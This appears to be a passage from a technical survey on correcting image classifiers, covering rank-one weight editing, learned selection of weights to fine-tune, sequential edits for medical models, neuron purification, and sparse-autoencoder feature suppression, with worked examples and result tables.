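A correction kept in a memory is easy to delete, but it applies only to images close to the corrected one. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) aimed to use one corrected picture to change how a network handles a pattern wherever it appears, including in other classes. Suppose a classifier recognises cars with ordinary wheels but not wooden ones. Training it further on a wooden-wheeled car might help with cars but may not help with scooters or trucks that have wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues instead make a small, calculated change to the weights of a single layer.

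### A layer as a store of keys and values

The method adapts one that David Bau and colleagues used in 2020 on networks that generate pictures, for instance to turn every dome into a tree. Both methods treat a layer as a store of pairs. At each position in the image, the layer receives a list of activations, the *key*, and produces another list, the *value*. For a linear layer with weights $W$, the value is $v=Wk$.

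The user supplies an *exemplar*, two versions of one photograph that differ in a single pattern. The car has ordinary wheels in the first version and wooden wheels in the second. The key $k^*$ is the layer's input at the wheel in the second version, and the value $v^*$ is its output at the wheel in the first. The edit uses $k^*$ and $v^*$ but not the class label. If the edited layer outputs $v^*$ when it receives $k^*$, the later layers get the same activations for the wooden wheel as for an ordinary one.

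Many changes to $W$ would achieve this, and most of them would also disturb other patterns. Santurkar and colleagues therefore allow only one kind of change:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions that the pattern covers, $f$ is the layer, and $d$ is the main direction of the new keys. The matrix $C=\sum k k^{\top}$ summarises the keys of ordinary images. Only the list $\Lambda$ is free to vary. In a linear layer, this *rank-one* update changes the output for any key $k$ by

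$$\Lambda\,\big(C^{-1}d\cdot k\big),$$

which is always the same list multiplied by a single number. That number is the familiar score $w\cdot a$ with $w=C^{-1}d$, calculated at every position in the image. The reach of the edit therefore has no cut-off, and the change is larger the more strongly a pattern matches.

In an invented layer with two activations, wooden wheels have the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Ordinary images vary mostly in the first activation, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}d$ is about $(0.07,\,0.8)$. This gives a multiplier of 0.68 for a wooden wheel and 0.07 for an ordinary pattern with the key $(1,\,0)$, so the ordinary pattern changes only about a tenth as much. Without $C$, the multipliers would be 1 and 0.6. The user supplies only one exemplar, but the method also needs many ordinary images to calculate $C$. Santurkar and colleagues used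 the whole test set, without its labels.

### From one police van to other vehicles on snow

In their first practical case, a VGG16 misclassified vehicles in snow. They took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture. The edit made the network's last convolutional layer respond to snowy road as it did to ordinary road.

They tested the edit on about 130 real photographs of snowy scenes from seven other classes, including school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. The edit lowered the error rate in several classes, while fine-tuning on the same picture brought no improvement.

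Snow also appears in classes such as "ski", where it may be useful evidence. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct classifications. The drop is small, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against the edit when a class can't be recognised without snow. The edit applies to every class, whereas ProtoPDebug lets users forbid snow for one class and allow it for another.

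The second case was a CLIP classifier that labelled household objects "iPod" if they had a piece of paper with that word on it. For the exemplar, the researchers pasted the typed word onto a photograph of a can opener, and they used the same photograph with a white patch as the target. After the edit, the classifier made none of these errors on six other objects with handwritten labels, so the correction carried over to new objects and from type to handwriting. Fine-tuning the edited layer and all later layers also corrected most of the errors. But when the training picture showed a teapot, the fine-tuned network began to associate "iPod" with teapots and became less accurate on real iPods.

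### Errors corrected in other classes

For a larger test, the researchers used programs that locate patterns such as grass, roads and wheels, and then gave those patterns a new appearance, such as snow, graffiti or wood. Each edit used three or ten exemplars from one class. Among images that the network had classified correctly before the alteration, they measured

$$\text{errors corrected}=\frac{N_{\text{pre}}-N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}},$$

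where $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the numbers of altered images misclassified before and after the edit. A negative value means that the edit caused more errors than it fixed.

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars, even when the test images had a different wood texture. In other classes, editing with three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. Fine-tuning on more exemplars often made the results in other classes worse.

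A value of 20% leaves four in five errors uncorrected, so these edits carry over to other classes but don't fix the problem there. The researchers also left out cases where the altered pattern was essential to the class, such as the dog in a picture of a poodle. They considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, which on ImageNet's 50,000 test images allows a net loss of up to 125 correct classifications.

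Fine-tuning probably did badly in other classes because its target is only a label. Given a picture of a van on snow labeled "police van", it can easily fit the label by raising the police-van score whenever there is snow. The edit's target is the original photograph, which is much more specific. The target can't be the whole explanation, though, because the edit corrected far fewer errors in all classes when Santurkar and colleagues kept the same target but allowed changes of any rank. They also found that matching the whole image worked better than matching only the marked region, possibly because the unaltered parts provide examples of what the layer should leave unchanged.

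Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, repeated the snow test on vision transformers. Their method estimates what snow adds to a class's average activations and subtracts it, either while the network runs or by permanently changing the weights. They compared it with retraining on labels and with DirMatch, which trains the network to give each snowy image the activations of its class.

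| Average accuracy on snowy photographs (2025) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Retraining on labels | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% |
| DirMatch | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Class vector, added to the activations | 69.7% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Class vector, written into the weights | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |

The test used only about 100 photographs, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. The large gap between retraining and the other methods in the two smaller networks supports the 2021 finding. In ViT-B/16, the standard deviation between classes after retraining was 48 points, which is only possible if most classes were near 0% or near 100%. But retraining did as well as DirMatch in the largest network, so it isn't always a poor choice.

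Kim and Do limit each edit to one class. Their program adds the correction to an image's activations only if those activations are similar enough to the class average (a cosine above 0.5). This would keep an edit meant for school buses from affecting "ski", but someone would have to repeat the edit for fire trucks.

### Learning which weights to change

To create an exemplar, a person has to know which pattern caused the error, where it is, and what the network should treat it as. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, ask only for a misclassified image and its correct label. They judge an edit by three standards that researchers had already been using for language models. If $x$ is the corrected image, $y$ its label, and $\theta$ and $\theta^{(e)}$ the weights before and after the edit, these are:

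- *reliability*: the edited model gets the corrected image right, $f(x;\theta^{(e)})=y$;
- *generalisation*: it also gets each neighbouring image $x'$ right, $f(x';\theta^{(e)})=y'$;
- *locality*: on all other images it behaves as before, $f(x';\theta^{(e)})=f(x';\theta)$.

A footnote defines neighbours as semantically similar images, "such as belonging to the same category or subpopulation".

The edit itself is fine-tuning restricted to some of the weights:

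$$\phi^{\star}=\phi+m\odot\Delta\phi .$$

Here $\phi$ holds the weights, $\Delta\phi$ holds the changes that fine-tuning would make, and $m$ has a one for each weight that may change and a zero for the rest. A second network, the *hypernetwork*, produces $m$ from the image. To learn which weights to choose, it needs many examples of errors and their corrections, which Yang and colleagues generate without human judgement. They paste a patch from one photograph over 5% to 33% of another, which tends to change the prediction, and use the prediction for the unaltered photograph as the right answer.

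Each round of training has three steps:

1. The hypernetwork selects weights for the altered photograph.
2. The classifier takes five steps of fine-tuning on that photograph, changing only the selected weights.
3. The program checks how close the new prediction is to the right answer and adjusts the hypernetwork to make a better selection. A penalty on the number of selected weights keeps the edit small.

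Training takes about nine hours on one graphics card. When a real error occurs, the hypernetwork then selects the weights and the program fine-tunes them on the correct label. The user can make the selection larger or smaller, and in the experiments it ranged from 0.83% to 12.4% of all the weights.

For the tests, Yang and colleagues collected images that a ViT-B/16 misclassified. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for pictures on which this network and a stronger one disagreed most, and two of the researchers checked the labels.

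| Images (2024) | Number | What the images in a group share |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 16 groups | 2,354 | The right label and the wrong one, such as volleyballs labelled "basketball" |
| Generated oil paintings, one group | 860 | The style, across 22 classes |
| Generated scenes in stage light, one group | 1,092 | The lighting, across 32 classes |
| Images for testing locality | 2,071 | The classifier was close to changing its answer |

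Each test starts from the original network, corrects one image, and measures accuracy on the rest of that image's group. Nearly every method corrected the chosen image almost 100% of the time. Correcting the rest of the group without disturbing the locality images was much harder, and the learned selection balanced the two best. Changing fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalisation. The learned selection clearly beat a random one only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the weights.

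Researchers have since disagreed about which part of the network to edit. Yang and colleagues edit the feed-forward layers, because fine-tuning the attention layers disturbed unrelated images too much. In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) found that attention has more influence on the predictions. They remove the features of the attention heads most responsible for an error, and report better generalisation and locality than earlier methods. Both findings could be right, since removing a few heads' features is a much narrower change than fine-tuning whole attention layers.

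### What counts as a neighbour

Two volleyballs that a classifier labels "basketball" belong to the same group in this benchmark, even if it was wrong about them for different reasons. Suppose someone corrects a photograph of a volleyball on an indoor court, and the court had caused the mistake. Here are four other images (the example is invented):

| Other image | Same group? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|
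| Volleyball on an indoor court, labelled "basketball" | Yes | Yes |
| Orange volleyball on a beach, labelled "basketball" for its colour | Yes | No |
| Racket on an indoor court, labelled "basketball" | No | Yes |
| Basketball on an indoor court, labelled correctly | No | No error |

An edit that stops the network from relying on the court would correct the first and third images. If neighbours are defined by the group, this edit fails to generalise because it misses the orange volleyball, and it breaches locality because correcting the racket changes the model's answer on an image counted as unrelated. Santurkar and colleagues' best result, in which a police van helped with school buses, would also breach locality if neighbours had to belong to the same category.

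A much worse edit could score well by making the network label every ball "volleyball". This would correct both volleyballs but misclassify the real basketball. The edit would still get a perfect generalisation score, because the correct label for every image in this group is "volleyball". The locality test might barely detect the error, since its 2,071 images average only about two per ImageNet class. A better check would include many correctly classified basketballs, especially ones on indoor courts.

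Favouring one label doesn't help on the painting and stage-light groups, because their images share a likely cause of error but have different labels. KE and MEND, two methods borrowed from language models, generalised poorly to these groups and had low locality on the photographs. This is what one would expect if their edits mostly favoured the corrected label, though the published results don't establish that.

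Models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem. In an example from *BalancEdit* (2025), someone edits a model to answer "Lenovo" instead of "HP" for pictures of HP computers. The answer should change for other HP computers but not for other brands. With existing methods, models may give the new answer even for an all-black image. BalancEdit tries to set how widely each edit applies, without changing the original weights. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that inadequate locality tests are the main reason people who deploy models often trust retrieval and memory more than edited weights.

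### Many corrections in a row

A classifier in daily use would need many corrections, and each change to the weights could undo an earlier one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, address this in vision transformers for medical images. They first find the layers to edit by adding noise to an image and restoring one layer's activations at a time, to see which layers bring back the right answer. They then choose 500 *anchor* images that the model classifies correctly, put the anchors' keys into a matrix $K_0$, and allow only changes for which

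$$(W+\Delta W P)\,K_0=W K_0 .$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only directions that the anchors' keys don't use. For example, if the third activation is zero for every anchor, the edit can freely change the weights on that activation. Santurkar and colleagues' $C^{-1}$ shrinks changes along common directions, while $P$ removes them. Another term in the calculation penalizes changes that would affect images corrected earlier.

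Liu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, with retraining on all the data, and with Yang and colleagues' method. The table shows how many of the edited images each method fixed and how many points of accuracy it gained or lost on separate test images.

| Results from 2026 | Skin lesions | Retina | Liver fibrosis, task 1 | Liver fibrosis, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93 of 93, −0.30 | 38 of 38, +1.50 | 10 of 11, −11.35 | 4 of 8, −1.42 |
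| Fine-tuning | 93 of 93, −4.04 | 38 of 38, −3.50 | 11 of 11, −29.79 | 8 of 8, −56.74 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 77 of 93, −28.38 | 27 of 38, −9.25 | 6 of 11, −33.33 | 1 of 8, 0.00 |
| X-Edit | 92 of 93, −1.00 | 38 of 38, −0.50 | 11 of 11, −5.68 | 8 of 8, −4.25 |

X-Edit did far less damage than fine-tuning. On the second liver task, with 141 test images, fine-tuning fixed eight errors but had a net loss of 80 correct answers, while X-Edit fixed the same eight with a net loss of six. The 2024 method did poorly partly because Yang and colleagues designed it for only one correction at a time.

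X-Edit's mathematical guarantee covers only the anchor images, not new ones, and protects only the class token, the entry from which the transformer predicts the class. The edit can still change the outputs for individual patches, which later layers mix back into the class token.

The table also gives little evidence about generalisation, because the fixed errors are the same images used for the edits. If the corrections had carried over to many similar mistakes, accuracy on the test images should have risen. With X-Edit, test accuracy fell on five of the six datasets and rose by 0.23 points on the sixth.

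Fine-tuning may also be a better method than these comparisons suggest. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that its bad reputation for editing language models comes from flawed implementations. A corrected version that trains only selected parts of the model beat the leading editing methods and handled 100,000 edits. The result may not hold for image classifiers, but it is a reason to test a carefully tuned version on them.

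Some newer systems let a program decide what to edit. *HypoLoop* (2026) checks each editing plan against new measurements and uses the results to choose later edits. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests an agent that diagnoses and repairs faulty vision models. The agent usually recovered far more than fine-tuning and the other controls on classifiers with faults outside its library of known ones, but it declared some faulty models sound. These faults are technical, such as a mismatch in how two programs resize images, so the agent is not spreading a person's judgement about a feature.

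In the classifier experiments, the corrections came from researchers or dataset labels. Research on models that answer questions about images is closer to correction by users. *ReasonEdit* (2026) edits such models on mistakes they actually made, using the correct answer and a person's written reasoning. It tests generalisation on new pictures that image generators make from captions. This provides plenty of neighbours, but the model wouldn't necessarily fail on them for the same reason.

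*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) starts from the answer a clinician wants and applies stricter locality tests. One checks whether the edited model still correctly identifies a different finding in the same scan. Another checks whether an edit made for one scan causes errors in follow-up scans.

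## Features that respond to unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated patterns. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to both lipstick and boars. Suppose a person sees only its lipstick pictures, judges lipstick spurious for some class, and has a program suppress the neuron. The suppression will also affect pictures of boars. CAVs avoid some of this problem by combining many neurons, but they need labelled examples of the concept.

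### Why one neuron responds to unlike images

The usual explanation is the earlier hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons, so different concepts have to share the same activations. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this sharing *superposition*.

For example, a hypothetical layer with two neurons has to represent three patterns. Fur raises only neuron 1, text raises only neuron 2, and mazes raise each neuron by 0.7 times the maze pattern's strength.

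| Invented photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fur | 10 | 0 |
| Clear maze | 7 | 7 |
| Faint fur | 5 | 0 |
| Clear text | 0 | 10 |

Later layers can still recognise a maze, because it activates both neurons. But someone who sorts photographs by neuron 1 alone will find clear fur at the top and mazes further down, so the label "fur" fits the strongest images but not all the weaker ones. No threshold on neuron 1 keeps all the fur and excludes the mazes. A threshold of 6 includes the mazes but misses faint fur, and 4 includes both. Checking lower-ranked images, as the crowd studies for Salient ImageNet did, would reveal the mazes but not a way to separate them from the fur.

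### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

PURE separates a neuron's images by looking one layer further back. It assumes that dogs and mazes activate the neuron through different units in that layer. For neuron $k$, the program calculates

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

for every unit $i$ in the layer before. Here $a_i$ is that unit's activation, and the derivative measures how much the neuron's activation rises when $a_i$ rises slightly. The product estimates how much unit $i$ contributes. If a dog and a maze both give the neuron an activation of 6, but through different units, their lists of contributions might be $(6,0)$ and $(0,6)$.

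The program does this for the 100 images that activate the neuron most and sorts the lists into clusters, usually two. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and the program assigns a new image to the cluster whose average list is closest to the image's own. A person could then judge each cluster separately.

Dreyer and colleagues tried this on the penultimate layers of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, the method separated orcas from printed letters, and badgers from ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Most of the network's 2,048 neurons seemed to respond to fairly similar images, while a few hundred seemed to respond to a mix.

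An earlier method clusters images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. PURE's clusters were more distinct, probably because the layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but a boat or an aeroplane in the same photograph also changes the layer's activations, even if it has nothing to do with why this neuron is active.

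The comparison used CLIP rather than people to measure how similar the images in a cluster were, and CLIP doesn't always measure this well. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills. That split could still be useful for a correction, since the triangular shape is part of a dog in only one of the two groups.

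PURE forms its clusters from only 100 images out of tens of thousands. A pattern that appears only at weaker activations gets no cluster of its own, so the program assigns its images to the nearest cluster. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters, and a few neurons seemed to respond to three patterns. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the purified neurons to correct models but leave this to future work.

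### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

More recent research mostly uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a new set of features for a whole layer. The version in Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, takes the list $x$ of 768 activations for one patch of an image and turns it into a list $f(x)$ of 24,576 features:

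$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the *encoder*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features can be inactive. The second formula, the *decoder*, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$. Training minimises

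$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j(x)|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when features are active, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. The loss is therefore low when the SAE describes each patch accurately with a few features. Training needs no labels.

For the invented layer, a suitable encoder could use these three features:

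- fur: $\text{ReLU}(a_1-a_2)$;
- text: $\text{ReLU}(a_2-a_1)$;
- maze: $\text{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-10)$.

Clear fur now scores 10 on the fur feature, faint fur scores 5, and a maze scores 0, so a threshold can separate them. The clear maze scores 4 on the maze feature. But a maze at half the strength has activations $(3.5,\,3.5)$ and scores 0 on all three features, so a search would miss it. A photograph with clear fur and clear text has activations $(10,\,10)$, which this encoder would represent as a strong maze. SAEs work best when patterns rarely occur together, which could be a problem for spurious cues because they often appear with the object.

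To retrieve images, a person marks some patches of a photograph, such as those showing a bird's wing. The program adds up the feature lists for those patches, picks the features with the largest totals, and shows the images that activate them most. The person doesn't have to put the cue into words or collect examples of it.

SAE features aren't always cleaner than neurons. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels or captions. They checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a feature make up a complete category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 matched a category almost exactly, compared with none of the network's 61,440 original units. Layer 36 of 40 had features for whales, for warships, and for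 sharks and rays. But at layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones.

This test works better for features that detect kinds of objects than for features that detect spurious cues. A perfect bird feeder detector would score badly if feeders appeared with squirrels as well as hummingbirds, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature responds to unrelated things.

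### Changing a feature to test its label

Stevens and colleagues treat the top images as the source of a hypothesis about a feature, which one then tests by changing the feature. Their program encodes the activations, changes feature $j$ from $f_j$ to $f'_j$, and decodes the result. It then adds back the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to rebuild, so that reconstruction errors don't affect the test. The steps reduce to

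$$x'=x+(f'_j-f_j)\,d_j .$$

Setting $f'_j$ to zero suppresses the feature and has no effect on images where it was already inactive. Plain projection, by contrast, changes the representation of nearly every image. Suppression can still over-generalise if the feature is also active for an unrelated pattern.

In one test, a classifier built on CLIP recognised a blue jay. Marking the wing identified a feature for blue feathers, and reducing that feature changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another test, a model labelled the regions of a beach scene. Suppressing a sand feature in every patch changed the labels of the sandy regions to "earth, ground" and "water" and had little effect elsewhere.

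Another example shows how easily someone can mislabel a feature by looking only at the images at hand. The researchers searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2 and found one that was active on several photographs of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

These are all selected examples. Stevens and colleagues don't count how often suppressing a feature had the expected effect, or how many correct predictions it changed.

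### Suppressing a spurious cue in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do measure accuracy in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer and tried to remove the effect of a known cue. On Waterbirds, the cue was the background. On CelebA, the task was to predict a person's gender and the cue was blond hair, the reverse of the task in the earlier experiments.

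They split the training images into a set $D_A$ with the cue and a set $D_{\bar A}$ without it, and selected every feature for which

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_A} f_j(x)\;>\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_{\bar A}} f_j(x)+\tau .$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a feature that averages 0.5 on blond people and 0.2 on everyone else is selected, but one that averages 0.5 and 0.45 isn't. The researchers chose $\tau$ by its effect on overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images, then set all the selected features to zero for the test images. CLIP classified the images by matching them to the class names, without further training.

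| Results from 2025, best layer for each dataset | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suppressed | 92.78% | 77.78% | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 92.64% | 77.78% | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Selected SAE features suppressed | 93.61% | 81.11% | 71.95% | 24.61% |

The gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, in which case the improvement would be six more images classified correctly. The table also shows the best of 12 layers, and Joseph and colleagues had already picked the best SAE for each layer. Still, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose in every layer, so the gain probably isn't just luck. On Waterbirds, though, suppression changed nothing in half the layers.

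When accuracy in the other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4 points, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, where guessing between the two kinds of bird would give 50%.

This selection requires knowing whether each training image contains the cue, so it doesn't spread a single human judgement. A person could instead look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and decide that it stands for blond hair, but the experiment doesn't test how well that would work.

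The same paper also tests misleading words written on objects, like the "iPod" labels in the weight-editing experiments. A program created the images with the cue by adding words to ImageNet pictures. To catch features that the selection rule had missed, the researchers added any whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected feature's, which brought the total to 495. Suppressing these features raised accuracy on three test sets of images with misleading words from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

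The correction used 495 features for a cue that people would simply call "text". Some of them may have been unnecessary, but suppressing only the one text feature a person had judged could easily leave most of the problem in place.

### Features that find images but don't decide the answer

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested individual features. The classifier, a ConvNeXt, assigned photographs to 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its final layers divide each photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the patches' activations.

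Sharma chose eight features whose top images looked fairly coherent. One mostly showed cockpits of old warplanes, and another the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one thing. A landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to engines. For each feature, the experiment used the 50 patches that activated it most and compared blurring part of the photograph with setting the feature to zero. The *margin* in the table is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

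| Change (averages over eight features) | Fall in margin | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature in that patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature in all 49 patches | 0.113 | 0% |

Blurring the regions changed the classifier's answer about five times as often as blurring random ones, so the classifier clearly relied on them. But suppressing the feature that had located them changed no answers. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and regions. Blurring landing gear weakens every feature that responds to it, but setting one feature to zero leaves the others active.

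The result may understate how useful SAEs are, because Sharma chose images that activated a feature strongly, not images the classifier got wrong. Many of them were probably easy for the classifier. A fall of 0.113 can't change the answer if the correct class leads by several points, but it could correct an error when two classes are almost tied. The study also covers only one classifier and one SAE.

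The class-score formula shows how a feature can find the right images without affecting the answer. If an SAE works on the penultimate layer, the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,(u_k\cdot d_j)+\text{remainder},$$

where $u_k$ holds the class weights and the remainder includes the constants and whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Retrieval depends only on $f_j(x)$, the feature's activation. The feature's effect on the score also depends on $u_k\cdot d_j$, which measures how far its direction agrees with the class weights.

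Suppose a feeder feature has an activation of 4 on a photograph of a bee at a feeder, and the classifier's score for "hummingbird" is 1.5 points above its score for "bee". If $u_k\cdot d_j$ is 0.5 for "hummingbird" and zero for "bee", the feature adds 2 points to the wrong class, and suppressing it corrects the error. If $u_k\cdot d_j$ is only 0.05 for "hummingbird", the feature adds 0.2 points, and suppressing it leaves the prediction wrong. Both versions would retrieve the same photographs, so the weaker one would still be fine for annotating feeders.

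The SAE's training doesn't use class scores, so a feature can be important for rebuilding activations but unimportant for the prediction. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this the "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap". When Joseph and colleagues raised 12,000 features in a late layer of CLIP to a very high value, one at a time, only 1,322 affected the model's output strongly enough to count as steerable.

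### Seeing what a feature encodes

Suppressing a feature shows whether the classifier's answer depends on it, but not what the feature encodes. Two features can be active on the same patches of the same birds, with one encoding whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To see what a feature encodes, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raise or lower it and use a second network to turn the changed activations back into a picture. The images that activated one feature most strongly showed birds with pale tail feathers, so it could have been responding to the colour, the pose or birds in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to colour.

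To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal language model, different kinds of evidence about a feature. They then showed it two new images that were similar overall and asked it to pick the one that activated the feature more. They tested two image networks on each of four datasets, with 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of network and dataset. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

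| Evidence about the feature | Accuracy, averaged over the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Strongest images | 66.8% |
| Strongest images and altered pictures | 67.5% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 71.7% |
| Strongest and weakest images and altered pictures | 72.7% |

Adding the weakest images improved results by about 5 points. Adding altered pictures as well gained one more point on average and improved seven of the eight results. For someone judging a feature, looking at weak images is therefore more useful than looking at altered pictures, and it takes less work. This matches Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that strong activations alone are a poor test of a neuron's name. Even with all the evidence, the model chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the pairs, though Gu and colleagues had made the pairs difficult on purpose, and people might do better or worse than the model.

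The altered pictures aren't fully reliable either. When the researchers fed them back into the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the features caused a classifier's mistake.

### What nobody has counted in these experiments

No SAE experiment in this section applies one person's judgement to other images and then counts the images it doesn't fit. The tissue-slide study mentioned earlier came closer, because its researchers judged each SAE feature once and applied that judgement to every slide.

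CelebA would be a good dataset to start with because every image already has a hair-colour label. A person could choose one SAE feature by looking at the images that activate it most and least, and label it "blond hair". Researchers could then use the existing labels to count how many images above an activation threshold show blond hair and how many images of blond people fall below it. They could also suppress the feature and count how many of the classifier's errors this corrects and how many new errors it introduces.
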